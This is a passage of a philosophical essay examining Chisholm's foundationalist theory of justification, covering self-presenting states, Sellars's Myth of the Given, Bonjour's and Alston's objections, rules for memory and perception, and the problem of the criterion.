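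These cases do not all count equally against Chisholm. Reports of dreams depend on memory, and he never claimed that memories justify themselves. The card shows that people are wrong about what they could make out at the edge of their vision, but he could treat this as he treated the 48 speckles, because it is a fairly complicated matter. The case of the dishes is harder for him. If Schwitzgebel does feel angry and sincerely concludes that he does not, then he has the feeling, considers whether he has it, and does not believe that he does. By the 1982 definition, feeling angry would not be self-presenting. Chisholm could reply that Schwitzgebel is angry without feeling it, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle who was right.

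The 1977 definition is harder to refute in this way, because it does not require people to believe what is evident to them. Chisholm could say that the anger is evident to Schwitzgebel, who has overlooked it. But if someone can sincerely look for a feeling, fail to find it, and still count as having the best possible evidence for it, it is no longer clear what "evident" means.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Chisholm held that reports of how things appear are *certain*, his highest rank of justification. Unlike Descartes, he did not hold that they are *incorrigible*, meaning impossible to believe mistakenly. A report can be certain without being incorrigible, just as the holder of a winning lottery ticket is entitled to the prize even though other people sometimes misread their tickets and think they have won. So Chisholm can say that a person who is appeared white to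 has the highest possible justification for believing it, although someone else may wrongly believe that they are appeared to this way.

Evidence that people make mistakes therefore does not refute the claim about certainty, but the last cold moment is a problem for it. The man still feels cold, though only just, and he hesitates over whether to say so. If "I feel cold" is certain for him, then nothing is more reasonable for him to accept, not even that he exists or that he felt colder at dawn. That is very hard to believe. When he woke up freezing, he could hardly have had better grounds for saying that he felt cold. Chisholm can keep his claim about dawn, but he has to drop the word "necessarily", which extends the claim to every moment until the feeling is gone.

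## Can an experience be a reason for a belief?

The man who wakes up freezing has good grounds for believing that he feels cold, and Chisholm says that the feeling itself justifies him. It is not obvious how a feeling could justify a belief. When one belief supports another, the claim in the first counts in favour of the claim in the second. A feeling of cold contains no claim, so there is nothing in it to agree with or deny. It can cause a belief, but a blow to the head can also cause a belief without justifying it.

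Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that philosophers had confused having a sensation with knowing something. The essay began as three lectures in London called "The Myth of the Given". Sellars did not deny that people can see that something is so without inferring it, but he objected to a theory about what such knowledge is like. He thought few philosophers had ever been entirely free of that theory.

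### Sensing red and knowing that something is red

His first example of the myth is the sense-datum theory. He thinks it combines two ideas. One is that people have sensations, such as a sensation of red, without having to learn anything first. The other is that people know certain facts without inference, such as the fact that something is red, and that these facts are the evidence for everything else they know about the world. Sellars argues that a sensation cannot also be a piece of knowledge of this kind, because the following claims are inconsistent:

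- A. Anyone who senses something red thereby knows, without inference, that it is red.
- B. Nobody has to learn how to sense things.
- C. People do have to learn how to know that a thing is of a certain kind.

If A and B were both true, a newborn baby who sensed something red would know that it was red before she had learned anything, which contradicts C. Giving up B would mean saying that babies have to learn to feel pain. Giving up C would mean saying that people can classify things without acquiring any concepts, which most empiricists deny. A philosopher who gives up A can still say that we need sensations to know about colours, but not that having a sensation is already knowledge.

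Chisholm's 1977 definition commits him to a claim very like A, with "it is evident to her" in place of "she knows", so the tired baby is a counterexample to the definition. His 1982 principle avoids the contradiction.

### Authority, and knowing that one has it

Sellars's other argument is about reports, and it appears in the part of the essay that an anthology reprints as *Does Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* He describes one form of the myth as the belief in a special class of facts. People can know these facts without inference and without already knowing anything else, and they are the final court of appeal for every other claim about the world. Sellars thinks philosophers have wrongly assumed that knowledge without inference must also be independent of other knowledge.

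Suppose Jones looks at a leaf and says "This is green". Sellars argues that his report expresses knowledge only if it has authority, meaning that it is worth believing. Its authority cannot come entirely from other statements, because Jones did not infer it. If it came from his following the rules for using the word "green", Jones would already have to be aware that the leaf is green, because someone who follows a rule acts on his awareness of the circumstances. The authority of his words would then depend on a nonverbal awareness that guarantees its own truth. Sellars calls this idea "the heart of the Myth of the Given".

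Sellars suggests instead that the report has authority because Jones is reliable. Jones tends to say "This is green" when, and only when, he is looking at something green in normal conditions, so other people can infer from his words that something green is there. But they can also infer the temperature from a thermometer, which doesn't know anything. Sellars therefore adds that the speaker must "in some sense" recognise the authority of his own report. Jones has to know that his saying "This is green" in normal conditions is a reliable sign of something green. So nobody can know by observation that a single leaf is green without also knowing some general facts.

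This seems to start a new regress. Jones presumably learned from earlier observations that he was reliable, and those would have required earlier general knowledge. Sellars replies that as a child Jones said "This is green" at the right moments without knowing that anything was green. Now that he has more concepts, he can remember those occasions, know that the things were green, and use this as evidence that he is reliable.

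This explains how Jones could come to have knowledge at all, but his memories and his general knowledge now depend on each other for support. Sellars accepts this. He says other claims rest on observation reports in one way, and the reports rest on other claims in another. In his view, empirical knowledge is rational because we can question any claim, "though not all at once".

The weakest step is the demand that Jones recognise his own authority. Alston (1983), in *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?*, objects that Sellars gives no adequate argument for it. Knowledge does require some connection between making a statement and the statement's likely truth, because a lucky guess is not knowledge. But a reliable habit provides that connection, whether or not Jones knows he has the habit. Alston adds that dogs and infants learn about their surroundings by perception, although they cannot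 assess their own reliability.

In an exchange about Sellars, Michael Williams notes that Sellars does not count merely animal knowledge as knowledge. Ernest Sosa prefers to recognise two levels, as Descartes did when he distinguished *cognitio*, or simple awareness, from *scientia*, the knowledge of someone who has reflected on it. Sosa's division seems sensible, but it does not let Chisholm ignore Sellars. A person who asks herself the Socratic question is already reflecting, so she cannot answer it by saying that a dog would not need to reflect.

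### Does "appears green" depend on "is green"?

Chisholm agrees that "This is green" needs support, but he counts "This appears green to me" among his examples of self-justifying statements. Sellars argued that a person cannot understand statements about how things appear before she understands statements about how things are. He imagines John, who sells neckties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. John shows a customer a tie that he takes to be green, but in daylight it turns out to be blue. He soon learns to say that such ties "look green" indoors. On Sellars's account, John is reporting an experience like that of seeing that the tie is green, while declining to endorse the claim that it is green. To do this, he needs the concept of being green and some knowledge of which conditions are good for judging colours.

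Even if Sellars is right about this, it does not follow that John's knowledge about ties and lighting *justifies* his belief about how the tie looks. As Alston points out, what we need to form a belief is different from what justifies it. A person needs vocal cords to make a spoken request, but her vocal cords don't justify the request. Similarly, someone might need to know how tired people behave to be able to think that she feels tired, yet not base her belief on that knowledge.

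Alston (2002) argues in *Sellars and the "Myth of the Given"* that even if nobody could have the concept of feeling relaxed without the concept of feeling tense, it does not follow that feeling relaxed involves using concepts. Similarly, the concept of looking green may depend on other concepts even if a thing can look green to someone who has none of them.

These replies protect Chisholm because he never claimed that a person could know how things appear to her while knowing nothing else. His thesis A requires only that every justified statement get part of its justification from a self-justifying one. Hicks's *Sellars, Price, and the Myth of the Given* gives another reason to think that part of Sellars's essay does not apply to Chisholm. According to Hicks, Sellars's argument about sensing is directed at an empiricist assumption rather than at foundationalism. The assumption is that an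 innate capacity for sensation is already a kind of thinking, and so could explain where our concepts come from. Chisholm's 1964 essay has no theory about where concepts come from.

Daduya (2025), in *A Social Foundationalist Response to the Epistemic Regress Problem*, answers Jeremy Koons, who has developed Sellars's reasoning into an argument that claims about how things are come before claims about how things look, in justification as well as in learning. Daduya accepts the importance of claims about how things are and proposes that the concepts people learn from one another in making them can serve as the foundation of knowledge. Chisholm could not adopt this proposal, because such claims do not bring the questions about justification to their proper end. If someone asks John what justifies him in thinking that the tie is blue, he can still mention the daylight. The proposal also has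 to answer Alston's point, because learning a concept from other people explains how John can have a belief about ties but not what justifies it.

### What Sellars wrote about Chisholm

In "Epistemic Principles", a lecture published in 1975, Sellars takes Chisholm's formula for where the regress stops to suggest an inference from a fact, such as my feeling tired, to the conclusion that I can reasonably believe that I feel tired. He objects that the premise can support this conclusion only if it is itself reasonable to believe. Once we add this, the premise is that I can reasonably take my feeling tired to be a fact. This restates the conclusion, so the inference doesn't explain why the belief is reasonable.

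One could try to improve the formula by saying that the person directly apprehends the fact. Sellars thinks this is implicit in Chisholm's view, since Chisholm writes in his 1966 book of a state of affairs that "presents itself". Sellars compares apprehending with hitting in baseball. A batter cannot hit without hitting something, but he can swing and miss. If apprehending a fact is like hitting, there must also be cases in which someone only seems to apprehend a fact, and we need a way to tell the two apart. Without one, Sellars says, direct apprehension is just an "ad hoc regress-stopper".

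Sellars explains why some beliefs seem to justify themselves. Jones sees an apple and thinks, "Here is a red apple". If someone challenges him, he can reason that this thought has just occurred to him in normal conditions, so there is good reason to believe it. His premise is that he had the thought, not that there is an apple. Because the premise mentions the belief he is defending, the belief seems to justify itself, although he is defending it by an inference. Sellars thinks Chisholm misinterpreted this pattern.

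The explanation may be right about apples, but it is less helpful for Chisholm's examples. Jones's premise is a report of his own thought, and we can ask what justifies him in believing that he had it. Sellars says that he used the same general strategy elsewhere for knowledge of our own minds. If this means that Jones must reason from the fact that he had a thought about his thought, he will need a third thought to defend the second. If Jones can simply say that the thought occurred to him, he has given Chisholm's answer.

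Sellars's objection to the formula also assumes that Chisholm offers the fact as a premise. Chisholm can say that the fact justifies the man whether or not he argues from it. Sellars himself gives a similar reply later in the same lecture. He considers someone who reasons that because there appears to her to be a pink cube here, it is highly reasonable for her to believe that there is a pink object here. A sceptic tells her to add the premise that she *knows* how things appear to her. Sellars replies that she implies she knows this, but that her reasoning does not need it as a premise. If that is a good answer to the sceptic, Chisholm can use it to defend "I feel cold".

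### Bonjour's first argument

Poston reports in *Sellars and Socrates* (2006) that Bonjour wrote his doctoral thesis at Princeton on the problem Sellars had raised, and that his later book brought it to the attention of many more epistemologists. In his 1978 paper, Bonjour gave two arguments against basic beliefs, meaning beliefs justified without support from other empirical beliefs.

He begins from the idea that we want our beliefs to be justified because we want them to be true. Whatever feature makes a belief basic must therefore also make it likely to be true. If we call the belief *B* and the feature φ, the following argument must be a good one:

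1. *B* has feature φ.
2. Beliefs that have feature φ are highly likely to be true.
3. So *B* is highly likely to be true.

Bonjour adds that the believer must possess this argument, and that its mere existence is not enough. To possess it, she must be justified in believing both premises. She cannot know both by thought alone, because *B* is an empirical belief. So her justification for *B* depends on at least one other empirical belief, and *B* is not basic.

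Alston accepts that both premises must be true but denies that the believer must be justified in believing them. For example, he often takes himself to know that his wife is upset, though he would find it hard to say how he can tell. Bonjour's main defence of this requirement is that accepting a belief without having a reason to think it true is irresponsible. Alston replies that we can hold people responsible in this way only if they can choose what to believe. Someone who sees a truck coming down the street cannot decide to believe that the street is empty.

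Bonjour's requirement is also hard for anyone to satisfy. Suppose I am justified in believing *B* only if I am justified in believing that *B* has φ. Then this second belief needs a feature of its own, and I need a justified belief about that feature too. The series seems to continue whatever structure my beliefs have, so it is a problem for coherentists as well. In his own 1985 version of coherentism, Bonjour had to presume that people's grasp of what they believe is roughly correct.

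Chisholm would say that my belief that I feel cold is justified by the fact that I do feel cold, so for him φ would be the property of being a true belief about one's own present feelings. The second premise is then trivial, since true beliefs are true. The first premise is that my belief about my present feelings is true, and to find that out I only have to find out whether I feel cold. The "other" empirical belief that Bonjour demands is therefore hardly different from *B*. Applied to Chisholm, the argument leads back to the statement he said we would have to repeat, not to a further ground.

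### Bonjour's second argument

Bonjour would not accept that answer. He calls Chisholm's claim that some states justify themselves an "extremely paradoxical remark", and says it hardly explains how this is possible. His second argument concerns the usual explanation, that people directly grasp what is given to them.

Suppose that the owner of the clock believes that it appears white to her. The usual explanation is that she directly grasps the fact that it appears this way, and that this grasp justifies her belief. Bonjour asks whether the grasp is a cognitive state, one that includes the thought *that* the clock appears white. If it is, we can see how it might support her belief, but it will need justification for the same reason that the belief does. If it is not, it needs no justification, but it is hard to see how it could give her a reason to think that her belief is true.

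A defender of the given might say that the grasp of an experience is enough like a belief to give support but different enough to need none. Bonjour replies that this trick would end any regress. For example, someone worried about an endless series of causes could invent "semi-events", which cause other events but need no causes themselves. He also thinks no such state is possible, because asserting something both allows a state to support a belief and makes it need support itself.

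The argument is strongest against philosophers who say that the grasp of a fact justifies the belief. Chisholm does not clearly say this. The first version of his thesis B mentions the "apprehension" of appearances, but he drops the word when he restates the thesis in plain terms. His definition of a self-justifying statement mentions only the fact that makes the statement true. Bonjour devotes one sentence to the possibility that the fact alone justifies the belief. He says this would return us to externalism, the view that something can justify a person's belief even if she is unaware of it.

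A state that asserts nothing may still support a belief. Donald Davidson argued in the 1980s that sensations can only cause beliefs, not justify them, because only beliefs and other attitudes to propositions can stand in logical relations to one another. Alston replies that some causes also justify. Paranoia does not justify my belief that there is a rabbit in front of me, even if it causes it. But the belief does seem justified if it arises in the normal way from the animal's looking like a rabbit, at least until I learn something that counts against it.

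Chisholm's examples are easier to defend than Alston's. The animal in Alston's example could look like a rabbit and be something else, but my belief that I feel cold cannot be false while I feel cold. The feeling can support this belief without being a claim itself, because the belief is about the feeling. But making a belief true is not enough to justify it. If someone has an experience of 48 speckles and guesses "48", the experience makes the guess true but does not justify it.

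### Reliability without a reason

Some philosophers accept externalism. David Armstrong, for example, argued in 1973 that a belief can be knowledge without inference if a law of nature connects the belief with the fact that makes it true. He compared the believer to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the temperature. The believer does not have to know that the law exists, so the regress ends.

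Bonjour agrees that this ends the regress but objects that it does so by dropping the requirement that produced the regress. An observer who knew about the law could use the believer as an instrument, as we use a thermometer. But the believer would have no reason to think that his belief was true, and from his point of view its truth would be an accident.

In 1980 Bonjour illustrated this with Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain matters but has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own power. One day his power leads him to believe that the President is in New York City, and the belief is true. Bonjour thinks Norman is irrational to hold it, because he has no more reason for it than for a hunch.

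An externalist can reply that Norman should distrust a belief that comes to him with no apparent source, whereas people have no similar reason to distrust their eyes. This explains part of our reaction to the story. It does not help someone who asks what her grounds are, since Norman could not answer that question even if his power were ordinary. For the same reason, Chisholm cannot accept reliability as a substitute for grounds.

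Bonjour's remark about facts suggests that Chisholm is an externalist without realising it, but Chisholm has an answer, provided that he can explain how a man is aware of his own feeling without bringing back a grasp that needs its own justification. His view resembles Armstrong's in that the believer does not need a further belief about what justifies him, but the two views differ in the kind of fact that justifies the belief. Norman could think about his belief all day without discovering his power, whereas the man who wakes up freezing does not have to discover that he feels cold, and from his point of view it is no accident that his belief is true.

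### Bonjour changes his mind

Bonjour later tried to provide such an explanation himself. The philosopher Susan Haack had argued in 1993 that coherentism cannot allow experience to be relevant to justification. In a reply to Bonjour, she welcomed his admission that coherentism fails for this reason. By 2003 he was defending foundationalism.

Bonjour's new view begins with conscious beliefs. When I consciously think that Socrates was mortal, I am aware of what I am thinking and that I am asserting it, not merely wondering about it. This awareness is part of what makes the thought conscious, not a second thought about it. It contains no claim of its own, so it does not need justification, but it gives me a reason to believe that I am having the thought. Bonjour says the same about sensations. To have a conscious experience of white *is* to be aware of its content, and no separate act of grasping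 is needed.

His later view starts from such cases, which he had set aside in 1978. To keep his second argument simple, he had assumed that the given fact was not itself a belief or other cognitive state, and he thought that dropping this assumption would complicate the argument without essentially changing it. The assumption excluded Chisholm's leading example, the man who says that he believes Socrates is mortal.

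The new view removes the separate grasp that caused the trouble, but a similar question arises when I form a belief about the experience. My belief that it is an experience of white classifies it, while my awareness of it does not. Bonjour says that I can directly see that the description fits the experience. But seeing *that* it fits sounds like a judgement, and a judgement could be mistaken. I can be aware of all 48 speckles without being able to tell whether "48" fits, so being aware of an experience is not always enough to tell whether a description fits it.

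### Direct acquaintance

Fumerton fills this gap with more awareness of the same kind. He uses Bertrand Russell's term "acquaintance" for a relation between a person and something directly present to her mind. Acquaintance is not a belief, and it is neither true nor false. For me to be justified in thinking that I am in pain, he requires that I be acquainted with the pain, the thought and the correspondence between them. Acquaintance with the pain alone justifies nothing, according to Fumerton, because there has to be a thought for it to justify. When I am acquainted with all three, what makes my thought true is directly present to my mind, and he thinks no better justification is possible.

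Fumerton thus accepts that acquaintance is not a judgement but holds that it can still supply a reason. The third part of his account, acquaintance with the correspondence, raises a difficulty. If I can be acquainted with the correspondence without realising that my thought corresponds to anything, my thought could still seem to me no better than a guess. If acquaintance with the correspondence always includes this realisation, it seems to contain a judgement after all, and Bonjour's question arises again. Fumerton can reply that acquaintance is too basic to explain in other terms. That may be true, but Sellars would ask how to distinguish being acquainted with something from merely seeming to be.

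Atiq (2026), in *The Normative Profile of Knowledge by Acquaintance*, raises the problem in a more general form. Many philosophers follow Russell in counting acquaintance as a kind of knowledge. But knowledge normally stands in relations of justification, sets a standard for other attitudes, and is something a person achieves. It is unclear how a state could do all this if it is not based on evidence and is not under our rational control. This is a serious problem for anyone who says that acquaintance is itself knowledge. Foundationalists can avoid it by saying that acquaintance helps to justify beliefs and that only the beliefs are knowledge. Chisholm would have to say this too, since he defines knowledge as a kind of true belief.

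### Which replies are open to Chisholm?

Chisholm can accept Alston's reply to Bonjour's first argument. Alston lists things that philosophers have proposed as justifying a belief without the help of other beliefs, and he even includes the belief's own truth, "for certain special cases". But he has a general possibility in mind and does not explain what makes those cases special.

Bonjour's later view explains more, and Chisholm could accept it with little change to his own. The sentence "I am appeared white to" describes a way of being conscious and mentions no object that the person must then grasp. If having the experience consists in being aware of it, saying that the fact justifies her belief amounts to saying that her awareness does.

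Fumerton's view would require a bigger change. If a person must also be acquainted with her thought and with its correspondence to the experience, then her justification is no longer "simply the fact" that she has the experience. Chisholm's 1982 definition already excludes the lucky guess, since it does not count sensing 48 speckles as self-presenting. But a belief that someone cannot help having is not automatically reasonable, so Chisholm still needs his separate principle that such beliefs are certain.

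He can also say that the ability to recognise white is a condition for having the justification, not part of it, just as the ability to read is a condition for learning from a timetable. Sellars would answer that the owner of the clock must know that she has this ability. Whether she must depends on what she is asking. If she asks what justifies her in believing that the clock appears white, she can answer that it does appear white. If she asks what justifies her in thinking that she *knows* this, which is Chisholm's original question, Sellars is right that she needs to know something about how far she can trust such reports.

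## How do reports of experience support knowledge of the world?

Suppose that the clock's owner is justified in thinking that something appears white to her, and that this justification needs no support. She still has to get from that belief to knowledge of the clock. Near the end of his 1964 essay, Chisholm points out that each answer to the Socratic question has two parts. Asked how she knows *a*, a person says that she knows *b*, and that if she knows *b* then she also knows *a*. The questioner then always asks about *b*, without asking what justifies the "if".

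In the hall, for instance, she says that she saw the clock this morning and that nobody would have taken it. This is a good answer only if someone who knows these two things also knows that the clock is there now, which is a further claim she has not defended. By the time she reaches "I think I remember seeing it", she has a "backlog of claims" of this kind. Chisholm concludes that her knowledge of the clock rests on these conditionals as well as on the given, and is justified only if they are.

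The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates a similar requirement with the example of someone who predicts Fred's death from a line on his palm. Even if she is right about the line, she has no justification for her prediction unless she has some for thinking that lines on palms are connected with how long people live.

Chisholm thought that questions about the conditionals would lead to at least three more kinds of stopping place, concerning memory, perception and truths known a priori (without evidence from experience). The 1964 essay discusses only memory and perception. In 1989, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he based a priori knowledge on "axioms", necessary truths that are certain for anyone who accepts them, such as that the sum of 5 and 3 is 8. Someone who knows that there are five cups on one shelf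 and three on another can use this axiom to conclude that there are eight. But no truth of arithmetic or logic lets her infer from how the clock appears that there is a clock, since she might be dreaming.

### Two memories that conflict

Chisholm found it hard to think of any claim about the world, apart from the self-justifying ones, that does not depend partly on memory. "I think I remember seeing the clock" justifies itself, but "I remember seeing the clock" does not. He therefore needed a *rule of evidence*, a principle specifying when what we think we remember justifies a claim about what we do remember. Chisholm suggests a provisional rule with two parts:

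- If what a person thinks she remembers does not conflict with anything else she thinks she remembers, she is justified in believing that she does remember it.
- If two things she thinks she remembers conflict, she is justified in believing the one that fits better with the other things she thinks she remembers.

Suppose the clock's owner thinks she remembers seeing it on the mantelpiece this morning, and also thinks she remembers leaving it at a repair shop yesterday. These memories cannot both be right unless the clock has come back since. She also seems to remember hearing it strike during breakfast and spending the whole of yesterday at home. The memory of seeing it this morning fits these other memories better, so by Chisholm's rule she is justified in believing it and not the memory of the repair shop. She could telephone the shop to check, but that would also rely on memory, since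 she would have to remember which shop she uses.

Chisholm had two doubts about the rule. First, nobody could say exactly what "fitting in" means without settling some disputed questions about probability. Second, the rule might be too liberal, because perhaps neither of two conflicting memories is justified. A stricter rule that counts neither as justified seems right when the other memories barely favour one side, but too strict in the example, where the visit to the shop has nothing else in its favour.

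If coherence among memories can decide between them, perhaps it can also justify them on its own. Bonjour argued for this in 1985, when he was still a coherentist, using an example from C. I. Lewis. When several witnesses independently tell the same story, we believe them, even if each is unreliable. Lewis thought that each report needed some credibility of its own, which the agreement increased. Bonjour replied that enough agreement would convince us even if each witness was more likely to be wrong than right.

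A calculation in van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* partly supports Bonjour. Suppose two witnesses independently report the last digit of a number plate, and each is right only 30 per cent of the time. Both give the right digit in 9 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3). If their mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, they agree on a wrong digit in about 5.4 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 9). So when they agree, the probability that they are right is 9 ÷ 14.4, or about 0.62. But if each is right only 10 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing, the probability stays at 0.1 even when they agree.

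The calculation also assumes that the witnesses really said these things. If we had reason to think the trial was taking place in a novel, their agreement would count for little. Similarly, agreement among apparent memories helps a person only if she actually has them, and van Cleve argues that she must know this without relying on coherence. Chisholm's "I think I remember" gives her that knowledge.

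Bertrand Russell raised the further difficulty that we rely on memory to tell which memories fit together. In van Cleve's example, I seem to remember seeing and smelling a skunk last night, and this morning I find the dustbin knocked over. These facts support one another only because of what skunks are generally like, which I also know from memory. Some memories must therefore justify beliefs before I can tell which of them fit together. The first part of Chisholm's rule allows for this, since a memory that conflicts with nothing can justify a belief without support from other memories. A coherentist could answer that memories justify one another by fitting together, whether or not anyone knows that they fit. But that is a form of externalism, which Chisholm rejects.

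### From a white patch to a cat on the roof

Lewis had tried to do without special rules for perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a claim such as "There is a doorknob" implies predictions about experience, and that these could justify the claim because each one that comes true helps to confirm it.

Chisholm objected in 1948 that a claim about a physical object does not by itself imply any prediction about experience. If "This is red" implied that red will appear to anyone who looks, the implication would hold whatever else was true. But a red thing does not look red under blue light. To get the prediction, we have to add that the conditions are normal, which is another claim about the physical world.

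Chisholm looked for rules that would lead directly from what people believe they perceive to what they do perceive. In 1966 he proposed that if someone believes she perceives a sheep, it is reasonable for her to believe that there is one. But if she knows that there are no sheep in the area and that many local dogs look like sheep, she is not justified in believing that she sees a sheep, even if the animal looks very much like one.

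The 1977 principles exclude this case by requiring that a person believe something *without ground for doubt*, meaning that nothing acceptable for her, alone or combined with other things, tends to confirm that her belief is false. What the woman knows about the local dogs is a ground for doubt. "Acceptable" is a level in Chisholm's ranking, below "beyond reasonable doubt" and "evident", and only what is evident can be known.

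| What a person believes without ground for doubt | Example | Status of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| She perceives something to have a certain property | I see a cat | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| She perceives something to have a sensible characteristic, such as a colour or shape | I see something white | Evident |
| She remembers perceiving something to have a certain property | I remember seeing a cat | Acceptable |
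| She remembers perceiving something to have a sensible characteristic | I remember seeing something white | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| She remembers being in a self-presenting state | I remember feeling sad | Beyond reasonable doubt |

Perceptions of colours give stronger support than perceptions of cats because it is easier to misclassify an animal than a colour. Memories of perceptions give weaker support than perceptions because either the original perception or the memory of it can be wrong.

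These principles alone don't allow anyone to know that there is a cat on the roof, because they don't make "I see a cat" evident. Chisholm makes such beliefs evident by adding principles about beliefs that support one another. In his example, I believe that I see a cat on the roof today, and that I remember seeing one there yesterday and the day before. I have no ground for doubting any of this.

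1. Today's cat is beyond reasonable doubt, because I believe that I see it. The cats of the last two days are acceptable, because I believe that I remember seeing them.
2. Together these propositions tend to confirm that there is a cat on the roof almost every day. When everything acceptable for me tends to confirm a proposition, that proposition has some presumption in its favour.
3. Each of the four propositions now receives support from the other three. Chisholm calls such a set *concurrent*, and he holds that if every member of a concurrent set has some presumption in its favour, every member is beyond reasonable doubt.
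4. If I believe without ground for doubt that I perceive something, and it belongs to a concurrent set whose members are all beyond reasonable doubt, then it is evident to me that I perceive it.

So it is evident to me that I see a cat on the roof, and if I do see one, I can know that I do. Coherence plays a large part in the third step, but only among propositions that already have something in their favour.

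My belief about yesterday's cat is still only beyond reasonable doubt, because the fourth principle applies only to what I believe I am perceiving now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of the 1966 principles explains how anyone can know about the past, and the 1977 principles do not either. So they do not explain how the clock's owner, out in the hall, knows that she saw the clock this morning. Chisholm admitted that the principles were only a rough outline, but this is a serious gap in a theory that began with her answer.

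### What Alston found

In the 1977 book, Chisholm tells his readers to expect rules by which, if one claim is evident to a person, a second is evident to her too. Such a rule could make a claim about the world evident to her on the basis of a report of her own experience. Alston found no such rule among Chisholm's principles. The principles about perception and memory start from what a person *believes* without ground for doubt, not from anything evident to her. The principle about what acceptable propositions confirm does allow some claims to support another, but the support is too weak for knowledge and need not come from reports of experience.

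One could defend Chisholm by saying that a person's own beliefs are directly evident to her, so the principles begin with something directly evident. Alston replies, first, that it may not be evident to her that she has no *ground for doubt*, because she may be unaware of how her other beliefs bear on this one. Second, the principles require only that she has the belief, not that it is evident to her that she has it, so they could all be true even if nothing were directly evident to anyone.

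Alston is right about what the principles state. If so, beliefs such as "I see something white" are themselves starting points, because they do not get their justification from other justified claims. They are about the physical world, they can be false, and a person can lose her justification for them by learning that the lighting is odd. The principles do not mention being appeared to in some way. Such experience is involved only because Chisholm uses "believes that she perceives" for a spontaneous experience that a person would normally express by saying "I perceive that…".

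Knowledge of the world then seems to rest on many separate supports, including some claims about the world itself, rather than on a foundation of experience alone. Chisholm may not have objected, since later in the same book he says that claims about the world can be justified by their relation to what is directly evident, by their relation to one another, or "by their own nature". In 1964 he had also quoted with approval Dewey's remark that colours and sounds are primary as tests of other claims, not as the starting point of inquiry.

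But other parts of his theory depend on the older picture. Suppose a woman mistakes a picture of a clock for a clock, and there happens to be a real clock behind it. Her belief that there is a clock in the room may be evident, but it is true only by luck. To keep such beliefs from counting as knowledge, Chisholm required a known proposition to have a *basis*, roughly a self-presenting proposition that makes the known proposition evident without making anything false evident. The woman's experience does not provide one, because it also makes it evident to her that the thing she is looking at is a clock, which is false. Alston objects that Chisholm's principles never identify which propositions about the world have a basis. They therefore cannot help us decide whether anyone knows by looking that there is a clock in the room.

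*The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm, 1982), a reprint of a 1973 lecture, contains a rule of the missing kind. Under this rule, if it is evident to someone that she thinks she perceives that a thing is white, then it is evident to her that the thing is white. Chisholm called the rule too generous and said it needed further conditions. If we add the condition that she has no ground for doubt, the rule still leads from one evident claim to another. Her lack of grounds for doubt need not be evident to her, because it is not one of her reasons.

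This repair makes some ordinary knowledge hard to explain. Under the 1982 principle about self-presenting states, someone who glances at the clock only to see whether she is late may have nothing evident about her own state to start from, yet she surely knows that there is a clock in front of her. The 1977 principles allow for her knowledge because they require only that she have the belief. They fit the metaphor of a building poorly, but they are closer to how people know things.

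The logical conditions in Chisholm's principles are harder to reconcile with his internalism. He rejected reliability as a justification because a person may not know that her source is reliable. But she may also fail to realise that her beliefs form a concurrent set, and Alston adds that she may not even have the concept of one thing confirming another. According to *Post-Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, Chisholm admitted in 1982 that knowledge does not depend only on what is self-presenting, but said that a person can always find out by reflection whether these conditions hold. That seems too optimistic, because working out whether one belief conflicts with everything else a person accepts can be a hard problem in logic.

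### What justifies the rules?

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, argues that we have to trust our senses to establish that they have usually been right, which is the natural reason to give for trusting them. If you believe that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I check by looking. If I use a camera instead, someone has to look at the photograph. People who trust their senses make successful predictions, but we have to observe whether the predictions come true. An argument from the senses' track record is not circular in the crudest way, because "The senses are reliable" is not one of its premises, but nobody could collect the premises without trusting the senses. Alston thinks the same is plausibly true of memory and reasoning.

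Chisholm compares his rules with the rules of logic rather than defending them by their track record, and in the 1973 lecture he says that adequate ones would be necessarily true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he probably thought we could know them a priori. But they are not much like "5 and 3 are 8". Chisholm accepted the 1966 rule about perception until the case of the sheep showed that it was false. The 1977 version may be just as convincing to someone who accepts it, so seeming true is not enough to make it certain.

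The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a dilemma. If the senses can give us knowledge before we know that they are reliable, knowledge seems too easy to get. If we must first know that they are reliable, we face an ancient puzzle, the *problem of the criterion*. To tell true appearances from false ones, we need a method. But to know whether the method is good, we have to check whether it picks out the true appearances, and we can't do that unless we already know which ones are true. Sextus Empiricus used the puzzle against the Stoics, and Montaigne revived it in the sixteenth century.

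Chisholm explains it with an image from Descartes, who compared his beliefs to a pile of apples. We want to throw out the bad ones before they infect the rest. With apples this is easy, because we know how a bad apple looks and tastes. With beliefs we have two questions, and each seems to need an answer to the other:

- A. What do we know?
- B. How are we to decide whether we know?

Chisholm uses the term "methodists" for philosophers who begin with the question "How do we decide whether we know something?" and use their answer to work out what we know. One example is Locke, who held that a belief must be suitably related to sensations to count as knowledge. Chisholm objects that such a sweeping rule is arbitrary when no cases support it. Locke's rule also excluded genuine knowledge, since Hume, following Locke, was left with little but his own present sensations. "Particularists" begin instead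 with the question "What do we know?" One of them, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, thought that a traveller whose road ends in a coal pit can tell that he has taken a wrong turning. Likewise, if a theory implies that we do not know we have hands, we can reject the theory.

Chisholm is a particularist. He starts with things he believes he knows, such as that many people are in the lecture room, and looks for rules that count these as knowledge and exclude clear mistakes. He revised the rule about sheep this way. This approach also leads him to trust the senses and memory until something on a particular occasion suggests they are mistaken.

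The sceptic can ask in reply why you need a method for sorting apples if you can already see which ones are good. One answer is that the rules describe what the clear cases have in common, so that we can apply them to doubtful ones. A doctor can recognise that many patients are ill before she has a theory of their disease, and the theory may later help her with a patient whose symptoms are slight.

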